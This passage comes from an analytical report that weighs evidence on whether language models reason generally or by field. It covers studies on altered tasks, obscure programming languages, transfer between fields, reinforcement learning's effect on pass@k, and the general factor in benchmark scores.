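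The threshold view could still be right about models that nobody has analyzed so thoroughly. To support it, researchers would need to find a part of a large model whose removal damages reasoning in many unrelated fields but leaves stored knowledge intact. They would also need to show that this part formed quickly and that reasoning in all those fields improved soon afterwards.

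## How performance falls as problems move away from the training data

The threshold view predicts that the performance of a system that can reason generally will barely fall as problems move away from its training data. The continuum view predicts a gradual decline, and the specialisation view predicts a sharp drop wherever the training left a gap. Researchers can test these predictions without examining a network's internals, but they need to know how far each problem is from what the model has seen. They don't know this for leading models, because companies keep the training data secret and there would be too much of it to check even if they released it.

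Researchers who train a small model from scratch know what it has seen because they choose every example. If the model fails on something they left out, they know why, but a large model with far more varied training might have succeeded. Researchers can also alter a familiar task, for example by swapping two kinds of chess piece, and this works with any commercial model. If the altered task is no harder in itself, a lower score shows that success on the original depended partly on familiarity. Researchers still can't tell from the scores how much practice the model had with either version.

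Researchers can also pose ordinary problems in a rare format, such as an obscure programming language. Rare formats are often awkward, so a low score may partly reflect their difficulty rather than just their distance from the training data. Hidden test sets keep the exact questions out of training, but not similar ones. ADeLe's atypicality grade only measures how unusual a task looks to a grader.

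### Accuracy along a line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, John Miller and colleagues (2021) tested hundreds of image-recognition models on pictures like those in their training data and on shifted ones, such as satellite photographs from later years or wildlife photographs from new camera sites. The models generally did worse on the shifted pictures, but the two accuracies rose together, and one usually predicted the other. When the two were plotted against each other on a scale that stretches out values near 0 and 100 per cent, the models fell close to a straight line. A few shifts, such as tissue slides from a different hospital, broke the pattern.

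The scale replaces each accuracy with a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so 80 per cent becomes 0.84 and 99 per cent becomes 2.33. Suppose that a shift lowers every model's score by 0.5 on this scale (an invented figure). A model with 80 per cent accuracy on familiar pictures then gets 63 per cent on shifted ones, a model with 95 per cent gets 87, and a model with 99 per cent gets 97. The loss shrinks from 17 percentage points to 2, although all three models are on the same line. A small loss on unfamiliar problems is therefore weak evidence of a threshold. A model that rose clearly above the line that the others follow would be stronger evidence.

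OpenAI's CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images. On several test sets whose images differed from the standard ones, it lost much less accuracy than other models that did about as well on the standard test. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training* (Fang et al., 2022) traced this mainly to the diversity of CLIP's training images. CLIP seems to have become robust because its data covered more kinds of images, which doesn't require a new kind of ability.

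In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues altered the rules of 11 familiar tasks and found a similar decline in language models. They asked GPT-4 and other models to add in base nine, to write programs in a version of Python that counts from 1 instead of 0, and to judge whether chess openings were legal with the knights and bishops swapped. In base nine, which has no digit 9, 45 + 36 is 82 instead of 81.

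GPT-4 was almost perfect at addition in base ten but made many more mistakes in base nine, though simple checks suggested that it understood the change of base. Models did better in bases eight and sixteen, which programmers use, than in nine and eleven. A person who had learned only the general method of carrying would have no reason to find base sixteen easier than base nine. Accuracy therefore fell gradually as the bases became less common. GPT-4 is long out of date, so these results don't show how large the drop is in current models.

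### Two operations on letters

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) ran perhaps the experiment that critics of machine reasoning cite most often. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, they trained networks with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters only on strings of letters, using two operations. One replaces every letter with the letter 13 places further on, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem required two operations in a row, and the model wrote down the intermediate string as its chain of thought.

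The models got every problem right when they had trained on the combination. Some had trained on replace–replace, replace–move and move–replace, so they had seen both operations in both positions, but they got only 0.01 per cent of move–move problems right. They always did the first step correctly, writing PPLEA for APPLE, but then apparently replaced the letters, as they had done after a move in training, which gives CCYRN instead of PLEAP.

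This sharp drop is weaker evidence against general reasoning than it looks, because a replacement followed every move in the training data. "After a move, replace" therefore fitted the examples exactly as well as the rule the researchers had in mind, and three combinations give a network little basis for learning the more general rule. In Raventós and colleagues' experiment, too, networks relied on the rules from their training until that training included many thousands of rules. Extra training generally corrected the letter models, even when only about 1.5 in 10,000 examples showed the missing kind of problem.

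Models trained only on replace–replace scored zero on a harder test, move–move. This test seems less fair, because the models had never seen what the move operation does and knew no English, so nobody could explain it to them, and a person in that position would also fail.

When Zhao and colleagues trained models on replace–move and tested them on move–replace, the models got every answer right but every intermediate step wrong. The order of these two operations doesn't affect the result, so a model could apply them in the order it had learned and still produce the correct string. With a third operation, for which order does matter, none of the answers were right either.

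The shape of the decline depends on the scoring. As the combinations became less familiar, the share of correct solutions dropped immediately from 100 per cent to almost zero, while the share of the text that needed changing rose gradually, from 0 to 13, 17 and 30 per cent. The gradual figures are probably not the better guide here, although Schaeffer and colleagues' argument about harsh scoring might favour them. They include credit for the intermediate string, which the model could already write, so a solution that is 13 per cent wrong isn't evidence that the model had mastered most of the new combination.

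Accuracy also fell sharply when the length of the strings changed. Models trained only on four-letter strings got none right with two, three, five or six letters, and they tended to add or drop letters to make four. Training on text of varied lengths made them more flexible.

When Zhao and colleagues randomly inserted, deleted or changed tokens in the questions, at rates from 5 to 30 per cent, accuracy fell smoothly. But average accuracy can fall smoothly even if the model fails abruptly on each question. Suppose that a question has six tokens that matter, and that noise hits each of them independently. All six survive in 74 per cent of questions at a noise rate of 5 per cent, but in only 12 per cent at a rate of 30 per cent. A model that solved every intact question and no damaged one would therefore show a smooth decline too. Some of the damaged questions may not have had a right answer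 at all, since changing a letter of the string changes the problem.

### Deeper problems and new settings

A better design would vary how much of the unfamiliar material a model has seen before. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, did this with 100-million-parameter models and computer-generated arithmetic word problems. A program first decides which quantities depend on which, then writes the calculation as a story, for instance about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. This let the researchers make a problem deeper by adding operations, or change its setting without changing the calculation. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

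In the depth experiment, prediction training covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. Afterwards the model occasionally solved problems with 11 to 14 operations but almost never solved those with 15 to 20. Reinforcement learning then made the model more reliable at a first attempt on problems of up to 10 operations, but it didn't increase the share of them that the model solved at least once in 128 attempts. So on these problems, reinforcement learning improved an ability the model already had.

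After reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, the model solved more problems in that range and more with 15 to 20 operations, which it had not practised at any stage. The share of problems solved at least once rose by up to 42 percentage points. Practice on problems that were much too hard helped little. Zhang and colleagues think this explains why researchers have disagreed about whether reinforcement learning adds anything new, since those who saw no gain mostly tested subjects that prediction training had already covered well.

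Performance fell more abruptly when problems moved to a new setting. The model first learned problems with 2 to 20 operations in one setting, but in a second setting it saw only problems with 2 operations, or none. Half of the reinforcement learning then took place in the second setting. The reinforcement learning failed if that setting had made up none of the earlier training, or 0.1 per cent of it. If it had made up 1 per cent, the reinforcement learning worked even on problems with 20 operations.

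Reinforcement learning can only strengthen successful attempts, so a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. A model that makes six attempts at each problem and succeeds on one attempt in ten will solve 47 per cent of problems at least once. If it succeeds on one attempt in 1,000, it will solve 0.6 per cent. A modest difference in prior exposure could therefore determine whether learning starts.

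The change in performance between 0.1 per cent and 1 per cent may be less abrupt than it looks, because the second share is ten times the first and a gradual rise between them would have gone unseen. Even 1 per cent is a lot of data, about 100 million of the 10 billion training tokens if the share refers to tokens. A network this narrow also has to learn the vocabulary of the second setting from scratch, whereas a commercial model has been trained on text about zoos, schools and thousands of other settings. A commercial model's performance probably depends on whether it knows the basic steps of a subject, and it should for most subjects that people write about.

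### Harder, combined or needing a new idea

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar separation in school and competition mathematics, with problems that people might really set. Its 40 programs generate problems in six areas, and it distinguishes three ways a test can differ from the training. The problems can be harder versions of known ones, such as counting rectangles in a twelve-sided figure after practising with eight-sided ones. They can combine two skills that the model practised separately. Or they can look familiar but need a new approach.

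An example of the last kind is counting the five-letter words that can be spelled from three c's, two a's and two t's. The usual method is to split the words by how many c's they contain. There are 40 with three c's, 60 with two and 30 with one, for a total of 130. If there are four of each letter, the same method still works, but it is quicker to count all 3⁵ = 243 five-letter strings and subtract the three that use a single letter five times, which leaves 240.

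Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, on about 1,000 problems of each kind. The table shows some of the changes in its accuracy.

| Practised skill and type of test | Change on familiar problems, points | Change on the test, points |
|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles, harder versions | +61 | +53 |
| Geometry, harder versions | +31 | +8 |
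| Matrix rank, new approach needed | +56 | −30 |

Training on easy problems improved accuracy on somewhat harder ones, but the benefit soon ran out. On greatest common divisor problems, for instance, accuracy at level 5 stayed at 3 per cent after training on levels 1 to 4. Training helped much less when a problem combined two skills. The model often became good at each skill separately but improved by only a few points at using them together, although two closely related pairs gained 7.5 and 15 points. On problems that needed a new approach, accuracy mostly stayed near zero. On matrix rank, accuracy fell from 70 per cent, presumably because training had reinforced the usual method.

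A single measure of distance from the training data would miss this pattern, because the type of change matters at least as much as its size. The result fits the continuum view, in which problems that need a new approach are further from the training data than harder versions of known problems. It is also what one would expect if a model learns only the method it practises, since training on a thousand problems from one or two templates creates little pressure to develop another method.

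Sun and colleagues also tested four leading models of early 2025, DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini, without further training. All four scored near 100 per cent on the easiest levels and fell towards zero on the hardest. Nobody outside the companies knows how this decline relates to distance from the training data. Small risks of error at each step of a long calculation would produce it even if the harder problems were no further from that data.

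Compounding errors don't seem to fully explain the failures, though. When DeepSeek-R1 failed to find the rank of a matrix, calculation made up about 65 per cent of its working at level 1 but less than 40 per cent at level 7, and guesses made up the difference. The calculations it did make were more accurate at the higher levels, so it seems to have given up on a method it could carry out. Developers can correct such a habit more easily than a missing ability, and models have since solved far harder mathematics, so the levels at which these four models failed are weak evidence about current models.

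### The same plan in words, graphs and code

A problem can also move away from the training data without any change to its content. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (Hofmann, Wan and colleagues, 2026) presents planning problems about everyday tasks in three forms. One form describes the task in words. For example, a salad needs eggs that boil for 10 minutes and vegetables that take 5 minutes to chop, and mixing them afterwards takes 2 minutes. With enough helpers, the salad takes 12 minutes, the length of the longest chain of steps that must happen in order. The same problem can also be written as a graph that lists which steps come before which, or as a Python program that searches for the longest path.

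The researchers trained small models from three families, with up to 8 billion parameters, on one form and tested them on all three. The models became much better at the form they had practised, but training on graphs or code didn't reliably help with the same problems in words. After training on graphs, one model answered a problem in words by adding up all the times, which would give 17 minutes for the salad. Reinforcement learning was the best method when the training and test forms matched, but it lost much of its advantage when they differed.

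Yet training on graphs helped the model learn from words later. A model with 1.5 billion parameters that trained on graphs for 40 steps and then on words for 40 steps got 78.2 per cent of the worded problems right. It got 69.8 per cent when all 80 steps were on words, and 43.1 per cent when words came first and graphs second. So the model had learned something about the procedure from graphs that it couldn't use in words until it had practised with words. Anyone who counted only success immediately after the first stage as evidence of a general procedure would have missed this. Starting with code instead of graphs did not help, so the benefit depended on which form came first.

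Hofmann and colleagues also compared whether a model's success on a given problem is better explained by its having learned many fairly similar problems or a few very similar ones. In the two-stage training, the correlation with success was 0.245 for the number of similar problems and 0.265 for the closeness of the most similar. They favour the second explanation, but the difference is too small to support it strongly.

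The experiment left out larger models because they already did reasonably well on this planning task without further training. It therefore shows how small models fail to transfer a procedure from one form to another, but not whether large models have one procedure for all three forms or have just had enough training on each.

### Programs in obscure languages

For large models, a rare format is the more practical test. *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go* (Han, Pari and colleagues, 2025) used two programming languages that hobbyists invented to be difficult. Brainfuck has eight commands, including ones that move along a row of memory cells and change the number in a cell by one. The simplest way to print the letter K, whose code is 75, is to add one 75 times and then print. In Befunge, a program lies on a grid and can run up, down, left or right.

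The tasks, such as printing a two-letter word or sorting five items, were trivial in Python, and the researchers gave the models the full rules and worked examples. Six models averaged about 12 per cent in Brainfuck and 29 per cent in Befunge. OpenAI's o1, the only one with extensive reinforcement learning for reasoning, copied a string in Brainfuck 95 per cent of the time but sorted five items correctly only 1 per cent of the time. GPT-4o never succeeded at either task. Han and colleagues concluded that the models' reasoning was tied to the languages in which they had learned it.

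That was in February 2025. The nearest thing to a rerun is *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, June 2026), which tested six newer models on 80 short problems in each of four obscure languages. The models could edit files, run their programs and submit each answer up to three times to be checked against hidden tests. The table compares the results with the scores the models' developers reported on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real repair jobs in popular Python projects.

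| Per cent solved | SWE-Bench Verified | Whitespace | Brainfuck | Mean of four obscure languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (extra-high effort) | 78.2 | 100 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.6 | 100 | 80.0 | 86.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.2 | 100 | 15.0 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73.0 | 88.8 | 6.3 | 32.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.3 | 81.3 | 5.0 | 24.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8 | 31.3 | 5.0 | 11.3 |

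All six look much alike in Python, and then some fall off a cliff while GPT-5.4 hardly notices the change. This resembles the invented threshold figures at the start of this report more closely than anything else in this section. (The near column may flatter the weaker models, since OpenAI found in February 2026 that leading models had seen some of the SWE-Bench Verified problems in training.)

This is harder to interpret because the best models succeeded mostly by writing Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code, though nothing in the instructions suggested it. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 submitted a 1,884-byte Brainfuck program it had written directly, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator that produced a working program of 24,500 bytes. When Sharma and colleagues forbade generators, Opus dropped from 64 of 80 problems solved to 27, and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29.

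So performance still fell with distance from the training data, but the best models had found a way to turn an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one. A supporter of the threshold view could fairly answer that this is a large part of reasoning, and that a human programmer would do the same. But people have written programs that generate Brainfuck before, so the idea may not have been new to the models.

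Sonnet still solved only 12 of 80 Brainfuck problems after being told the strategy in words. With a small library of Python tools for building generators, which contained no solutions, it solved 64, as many as Opus had. Haiku went only from 4 to 7. The 65-point gap between Sonnet and Opus therefore came largely from one thing that Sonnet lacked and the library supplied. It was specific to Brainfuck, because the two models solved the same number of problems in Befunge. If Opus had a single general ability that Sonnet lacked, there should have been a gap in both languages.

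These results are not directly comparable with those from 2025, because the newer models could run their programs and correct them, which o1 could not, and the problems were different. Even so, 27 and 29 problems out of 80 without generators is much higher than o1's 1 per cent on sorting.

### Whether the reasoning is a mirage

Zhao and colleagues generalized well beyond the inflexibility of two-operation models. They call chain-of-thought reasoning a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution, and they expect its success to depend on how far test problems are from the training data, not on a model's size or design. To support this, they trained two larger models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on the letter problems and found similar declines.

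They also prove a theorem that limits how much a model's error can rise when the test distribution differs from the training distribution. The distance between the two is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event, so it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. If the largest possible error is 1, the test error is at most the training error plus twice this distance, apart from a term for random sampling. If a tenth of the test problems are of a completely new kind and nothing else has changed, the distance is 0.1, so the failure rate can rise by at most 20 percentage points under the theorem. This limit is loose, because failing every new problem would add at most 10 points.

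But the theorem only limits how badly a model can do. For problems that never appeared in training, it allows an error of up to 200 per cent, so it is consistent with anything from perfect success to total failure. The case for a mirage therefore rests on the experiments.

The main reply is that models trained on a single task never had the variety that might have produced generality. Making the networks bigger doesn't answer this, because a network with 3 billion parameters may still be trained on only three combinations of operations. Further training a large model on one narrow task doesn't answer it either, because that may only teach the model a narrow habit. LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B gave random answers before this training, so the questions probably didn't explain the operations. A fairer test of a broadly trained model would describe the two operations in plain words and ask the model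 to combine them. Gemini 3.1 Pro's wins in the hidden-rule games, after Battleday and colleagues told it the rules, suggest that a current model would do well.

The word "mirage" also doesn't fit Zhang and colleagues' finding that a small network had some ability outside its training distribution. After practice on problems with 11 to 14 operations, the network solved more problems with up to 20 operations. The ability was limited but real, and the researchers knew exactly what the network had been trained on.

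Once researchers publish a problem that models fail, developers can train on similar problems. If a newer model then passes the test, this shows that one gap in the training data has closed, but other gaps may still matter. This weakens a common argument from defenders of current models, that newer ones pass tests that older ones failed, as they have in Brainfuck. It would be better evidence if a model improved about as much on unpublished problems as on well-known ones.

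The cleanest experiment would be to repeat Zhang and colleagues' design at the scale of a leading model. The model would be trained without one subject, then with that subject as 0.1 per cent and 1 per cent of the training data, to measure how far performance on it falls each time. Only a few companies could afford this, and none is publicly known to have done it.

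## Whether skill gained in one field carries over to others

If general reasoning is a single capability, a model that strengthens it by practising mathematics should also get better at planning a journey or reading a contract. On the specialisation view, the model should get better at mathematics and little else, much as chess lessons mostly improve people's chess. On the continuum view, it should improve more in fields that more closely resemble mathematics. Models suit this test better than people do, because researchers can train copies of the same model on different subjects.

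### Mathematics as the only subject

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, first examined more than 20 freely available models tuned for reasoning. For most of the models that did well in mathematics, the gains had not carried over to other fields. But the models differed in size, design and data, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment on one base model with 14 billion parameters, Qwen3-14B-Base.

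They trained copies of it only on mathematics problems. One copy learned by imitation, predicting the tokens of correct solutions that a larger model wrote. Another learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each right answer. The table gives average scores on groups of four tests.

| Average score | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
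| Other reasoning (science, programming, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Other language tasks (such as conversation and following instructions) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.)

Imitation and reinforcement learning taught mathematics about equally well, but imitation greatly worsened performance in other areas. On a test of spotting made-up facts, the score fell from 35.7 to 2.3 after imitation but rose to 40.7 after reinforcement learning.

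The gains in other reasoning are less impressive than the averages suggest, because most of them come from the planning test, where the score rose from 10.7 to 68.6 after imitation and to 65.4 after reinforcement learning. The jump is so large, and so similar under both methods, that the untrained model may mostly have failed to give its answers in the required form. Without the planning test, the average rises from 36.6 to only 37.5 after imitation, and to 46.2 after reinforcement learning. The gain from reinforcement learning is real but uneven, at 15 points in science, 11 in programming and under 3 in medicine. It is roughly larger the more a subject resembles mathematics, as the continuum view would predict, though three tests are little evidence.

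Huan and colleagues also measure transfer with an index that divides the relative gain in other fields by the relative gain in mathematics. The index can be very misleading when the gain in mathematics is small. A third copy of the model, which imitated solutions written without long reasoning, scored 741.5 on the index for other reasoning, while the copy trained with reinforcement learning scored 79.6. The third copy scored so high because it had improved greatly at planning but barely at mathematics, and it had got worse at programming and medicine.

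Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the model's token probabilities much less than imitation did. With reinforcement learning, the words whose ranking moved most were logical ones such as "but" and "so", while imitation also moved many words unrelated to the task. So part of the advantage of reinforcement learning is that the model forgets less. Keeping an old skill is useful, but it isn't evidence that practice in mathematics strengthened that skill.

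### Six fields, one at a time

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) covers six fields: mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and "simulation", which mostly means predicting a program's output without running it. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from a single field, then tested them on all six.

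Scores in mathematics, programming and science rose even when the model had practised something else, but scores in logic, simulation and tables rose mainly when it had practised that same field. Cheng and colleagues suggest that prediction training had already covered the first three fields heavily, so almost any reinforcement learning could bring out what the model had learned there. This fits Zhang, Neubig and Yue's finding that small models needed some earlier exposure to a setting before reinforcement learning worked in it.

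This pattern is hard to explain if reasoning is a single ability that grows with practice. Logic puzzles require very little besides reasoning, so practice in other fields should then have improved performance on them at least as much as on science.

Even in the three receptive fields, practice in other fields raised scores mainly on easier tests, such as simple programming tasks and standard mathematics problems. Scores rose much less on AIME problems and competitive programming. When a 7-billion-parameter model practised mainly difficult mathematics instead of a mixture, its AIME score rose from 15.8 to 21.7 per cent, but its score on simple programming tasks fell from 82.3 to 73.1 per cent.

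Two models built on the same 32-billion-parameter base show how much a model's skill can differ between fields. Open-Reasoner-Zero, trained mainly on mathematics, scored 47.5 per cent on the AIME and 0.5 per cent on zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to work out who lives where and owns what. Cheng and colleagues' model, trained on all six fields, including zebra puzzles, scored 34.9 per cent on the AIME and 45.2 per cent on the puzzles. However, the marking gave partial credit, so Open-Reasoner-Zero's near-zero score may mean that it did not format its answers as the test required.

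A model trained on all six fields together, with 3,000 problems from each, did about as well in every field as a model trained only on that field, and sometimes better. Goldfeder and colleagues had warned that tasks might compete for capacity in a single network. There was little sign of this with six fields and this amount of training.

### Logic without subject matter

If reasoning has a core, practice on pure logic might improve it more directly than practice on mathematics. In *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained language models on three kinds of symbolic problem that involve no facts about the world.

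The deduction task was to find truth values that make a formula true. In "(A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B)", B must be false, so A must be true, and therefore C must be true. The induction task was to continue a sequence of numbers, and the abduction task was to work backwards from a goal to the facts that would make it true. Two models with about 8 billion parameters each were trained to imitate solutions written by larger models. They were then tested on tasks in ordinary language, such as solving detective puzzles and checking claims from Twitter and Wikipedia.

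Scores on these tests rose by up to 14.6 points. Practice in deduction helped most, with best averages of 70.1 for one model and 58.7 for the other. It was also the most likely to help with the other two symbolic tasks, while practice in abduction seldom helped with anything else.

This result is evidence that practice without subject matter can help with problems that involve a lot of it, which seems to support the idea of a general capability. But the gain of 14.6 is the largest among dozens of combinations of model, teacher, method and type of practice. The best result from practising all three kinds of reasoning together was also slightly worse than the best result from practising just one, although one might expect a general skill to benefit from variety.

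The choice of teacher raises a bigger doubt about whether skill in deduction carried over. One of the two larger models, Llama-3.3-70B, solved only 33 per cent of the deduction problems and 16 per cent of the abduction problems, and Cao and colleagues did not remove its faulty solutions. Yet both students got their best average scores on problems in ordinary language by imitating its attempts at deduction. On the symbolic problems, one of the students got worse in 43 of 48 cases after learning from this teacher. The students may therefore have learned a methodical way of working, such as listing the conditions and checking them in turn, more than any skill in deduction. This way of working is useful in many subjects, but a model can learn it without crossing any threshold in its underlying mechanism.

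### What reinforcement learning adds

All this assumes that training gives a model something new to carry over. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) doubt that reinforcement learning does this. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning using pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right.

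Suppose a base model has a 2 per cent chance of solving each problem in a set on any one attempt. It would solve about 2 per cent of the problems with one attempt each, but over 99 per cent with 256 attempts each. After training, it solves 70 per cent of the problems nine times out of ten and never solves the rest. It now solves about 63 per cent with one attempt each, but only 70 per cent with 256. Users would prefer the trained model, even though it can no longer solve some problems that the base model could.

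Yue and colleagues found curves of this shape in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better when each model had one or a few attempts, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On one set of problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. The base models were also already reasonably likely to produce the trained models' solutions. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to find reasoning it could already produce, but does not add new reasoning. Imitating a stronger model did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

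Some correct answers could be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues checked some of the hardest solved problems by hand. The base model had written at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems from a school mathematics set, and for five of the six AIME problems they could judge. In programming, guessing hardly ever works because a solution has to pass a series of tests.

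Cheng and colleagues repeated the comparison and found that the result depended on the task and the model. On the AIME, their 7-billion-parameter base model overtook its trained version at 64 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would predict, but the 32-billion-parameter base model never overtook its own. On zebra puzzles, which are probably rarer in the text models learn from, both trained models solved problems that their base models did not. The trained models also did better at high numbers of attempts under settings that made their attempts more varied, so some of the range they lost in training was due to their attempts becoming more alike.

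*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) looked at individual problems instead of totals during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Some problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, while others stopped being solvable. The losses increasingly cancelled the gains, so the total can fall even when a model gains new abilities.

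However, failing 256 times doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77 per cent chance of failing all 256. If it then makes 256 more attempts without any training, it has a 23 per cent chance of solving the problem at least once, and that success would look like a new ability. Gains after training show that the model's range has grown only if they exceed what a second batch of attempts by the untrained model would produce.

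The losses have a plausible explanation too. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), they should occur mainly on problems the base model rarely solves. On those problems, every attempt in a round often fails, so the model may settle on a wrong approach before it produces a right one that can be rewarded.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests a way to reconcile the two sides. Training makes the model more reliable at steps it can already do, which lets it complete long chains of those steps. On a problem with 20 steps, raising the reliability of each step from 60 to 95 per cent raises the success rate from about one in 27,000 attempts to more than one in three. At the lower rate, 256 attempts would almost never include a success. In practice, the model can now solve a problem it couldn't solve before, although only its reliability has changed.

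This account of the dispute seems the most convincing, and it makes the disagreement largely a matter of definition. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, likewise says the outcome depends on how close a task is to the limit of what the base model can do. The dispute continues, however. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (November 2026) reports that reinforcement learning changed models' final output but not how they represented arithmetic errors internally.

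If Yue and colleagues are right, any generality a model has must come from prediction training or imitation. A supporter of the threshold view could accept that, because the decisive change would have happened before reinforcement learning, which would only make it visible. OpenAI's chief scientist reported that groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems began when the company moved to a better base model, which fits this view. But outsiders can't run the comparison on OpenAI's models, and nearly all the published experiments used small models with far less reinforcement learning than a commercial model gets.

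### Hard problems that need little knowledge

*GENERAL365* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models that prove theorems also do well on puzzles that need only school knowledge. It contains 365 such problems and three variants of each. The best of 26 models, Gemini 3 Pro, got 62.8 per cent right.

In one problem, five people, A to E, stand in a line from youngest to oldest. The solver gets 15 clues and must multiply together all of C's possible ages. A stands next to B and C next to D, D is five years older than B, and E is older than A, so A and B must come first. The second person is from South Africa and A is from Morocco, so A is at the front. One person is 35, the other four ages add up to 51, and two people are 12. The only ages that fit are 10 for A, 12 for B and 17 for D. C and E are 12 and 35, in either order, so the answer is 12 × 35 = 420. The seven clues about clothes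 and shoes don't affect the answer.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models' reasoning depends heavily on the field, because leading models score nearly perfectly on well-known mathematics tests. But they had removed problems that top models solved easily from their own test, as Kelly and colleagues did with their elementary questions. Nobody filtered the mathematics tests this way, so the score of 62.8 is not comparable with the near-perfect mathematics scores. The models also date from early 2026 or before, and Gemini 3 Pro has had several successors.

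Differences between models on the same problems are better evidence. GLM-5 beat Gemini 3 Pro on problems that require going through many cases, 69.1 to 64.3 per cent, but lost on problems with hidden information, 55.4 to 68.8 per cent. If the models differed only in how much general reasoning ability they had, the same one should win in both categories, apart from chance. Still, models near the top of the overall ranking did better than those near the bottom in almost every category.

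*Evaluating LLM Reasoning Beyond Correctness and CoT* (Abbasloo, 2026) tests for unevenness by challenging a model's answers. After the model answers a question, a second copy of it argues against the answer, whether or not the answer is right. The first copy reads the objection and gives a final answer. On school mathematics problems, the score of OpenAI's o3 fell only from 97.1 to 93.6 per cent, while GPT-5-chat's fell from 96.4 to 56.2 per cent.

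How well a model held up depended on the subject. DeepSeek-R1 did best in quantitative subjects such as mathematics and physics and was much weaker on moral questions. Llama-3.3-70B kept a score of 89.5 per cent on the mathematics problems, among the best of the 21 models, but only 58.3 per cent on the multi-subject exam MMLU, among the worst. Abbasloo takes this as a sign that apparent reasoning ability often reflects how much of each subject was in a model's training data.

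However, giving in to a bad argument is a different failing from being unable to reason. The instructions told the model to update its answer in light of the other copy's comments, so a compliant model would lose points for deferring to them. False objections are also easier to refute in some subjects than in others. A model can redo a sum, but it has no such check in a dispute about ethics. Even a perfectly general reasoner would therefore look better in mathematics, although this wouldn't explain why the models' rankings changed between tests.

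### One factor in many scores

The main statistical argument for a single capability is that models strong in one field tend to be strong in almost all others. Charles Spearman noticed a similar pattern in people in 1904, when he found that those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that all the tests draw on a general ability, g. Researchers often measure g as the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between people. In humans, this general factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance in scores.

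In language models, the general factor usually accounts for more of the variation in test scores. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found that it accounted for 66 per cent across 12 tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75 per cent for 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found 90 per cent, though for only 19 models on five benchmarks.

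Ryan Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities*, found three related factors instead of one, and called them reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found that one component accounted for most of the variation between models, and that within a family of models it rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute. Epoch's index is similarly based on the assumption that each model has one overall ability.

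A general factor doesn't require a general ability, as the psychologist Godfrey Thomson had realised by 1914. It could arise from 1,000 unrelated skills, with a person's level in each set by chance. Each test would draw on 500 of the skills, picked at random, and the score would be the sum of the person's levels in those 500.

The chance that two tests both use a given skill is ½ × ½ = ¼, so they share about 250 of the 1,000 skills. If each skill has a variance of 1, each score has a variance of 500 and the two scores have a covariance of 250, so their correlation is 250/500 = 0.5. With five such tests, the general factor accounts for (1 + 4 × 0.5)/5 = 60 per cent of the variance. This is at the top of the human range, even though no skill helps with any other.

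*Measuring mental capacity*, a later comparison of Thomson's and Spearman's models, describes them as statistically indistinguishable, although they give radically different accounts of how the brain works. Correlations between test scores therefore cannot show whether the scores reflect one general ability or many overlapping skills.

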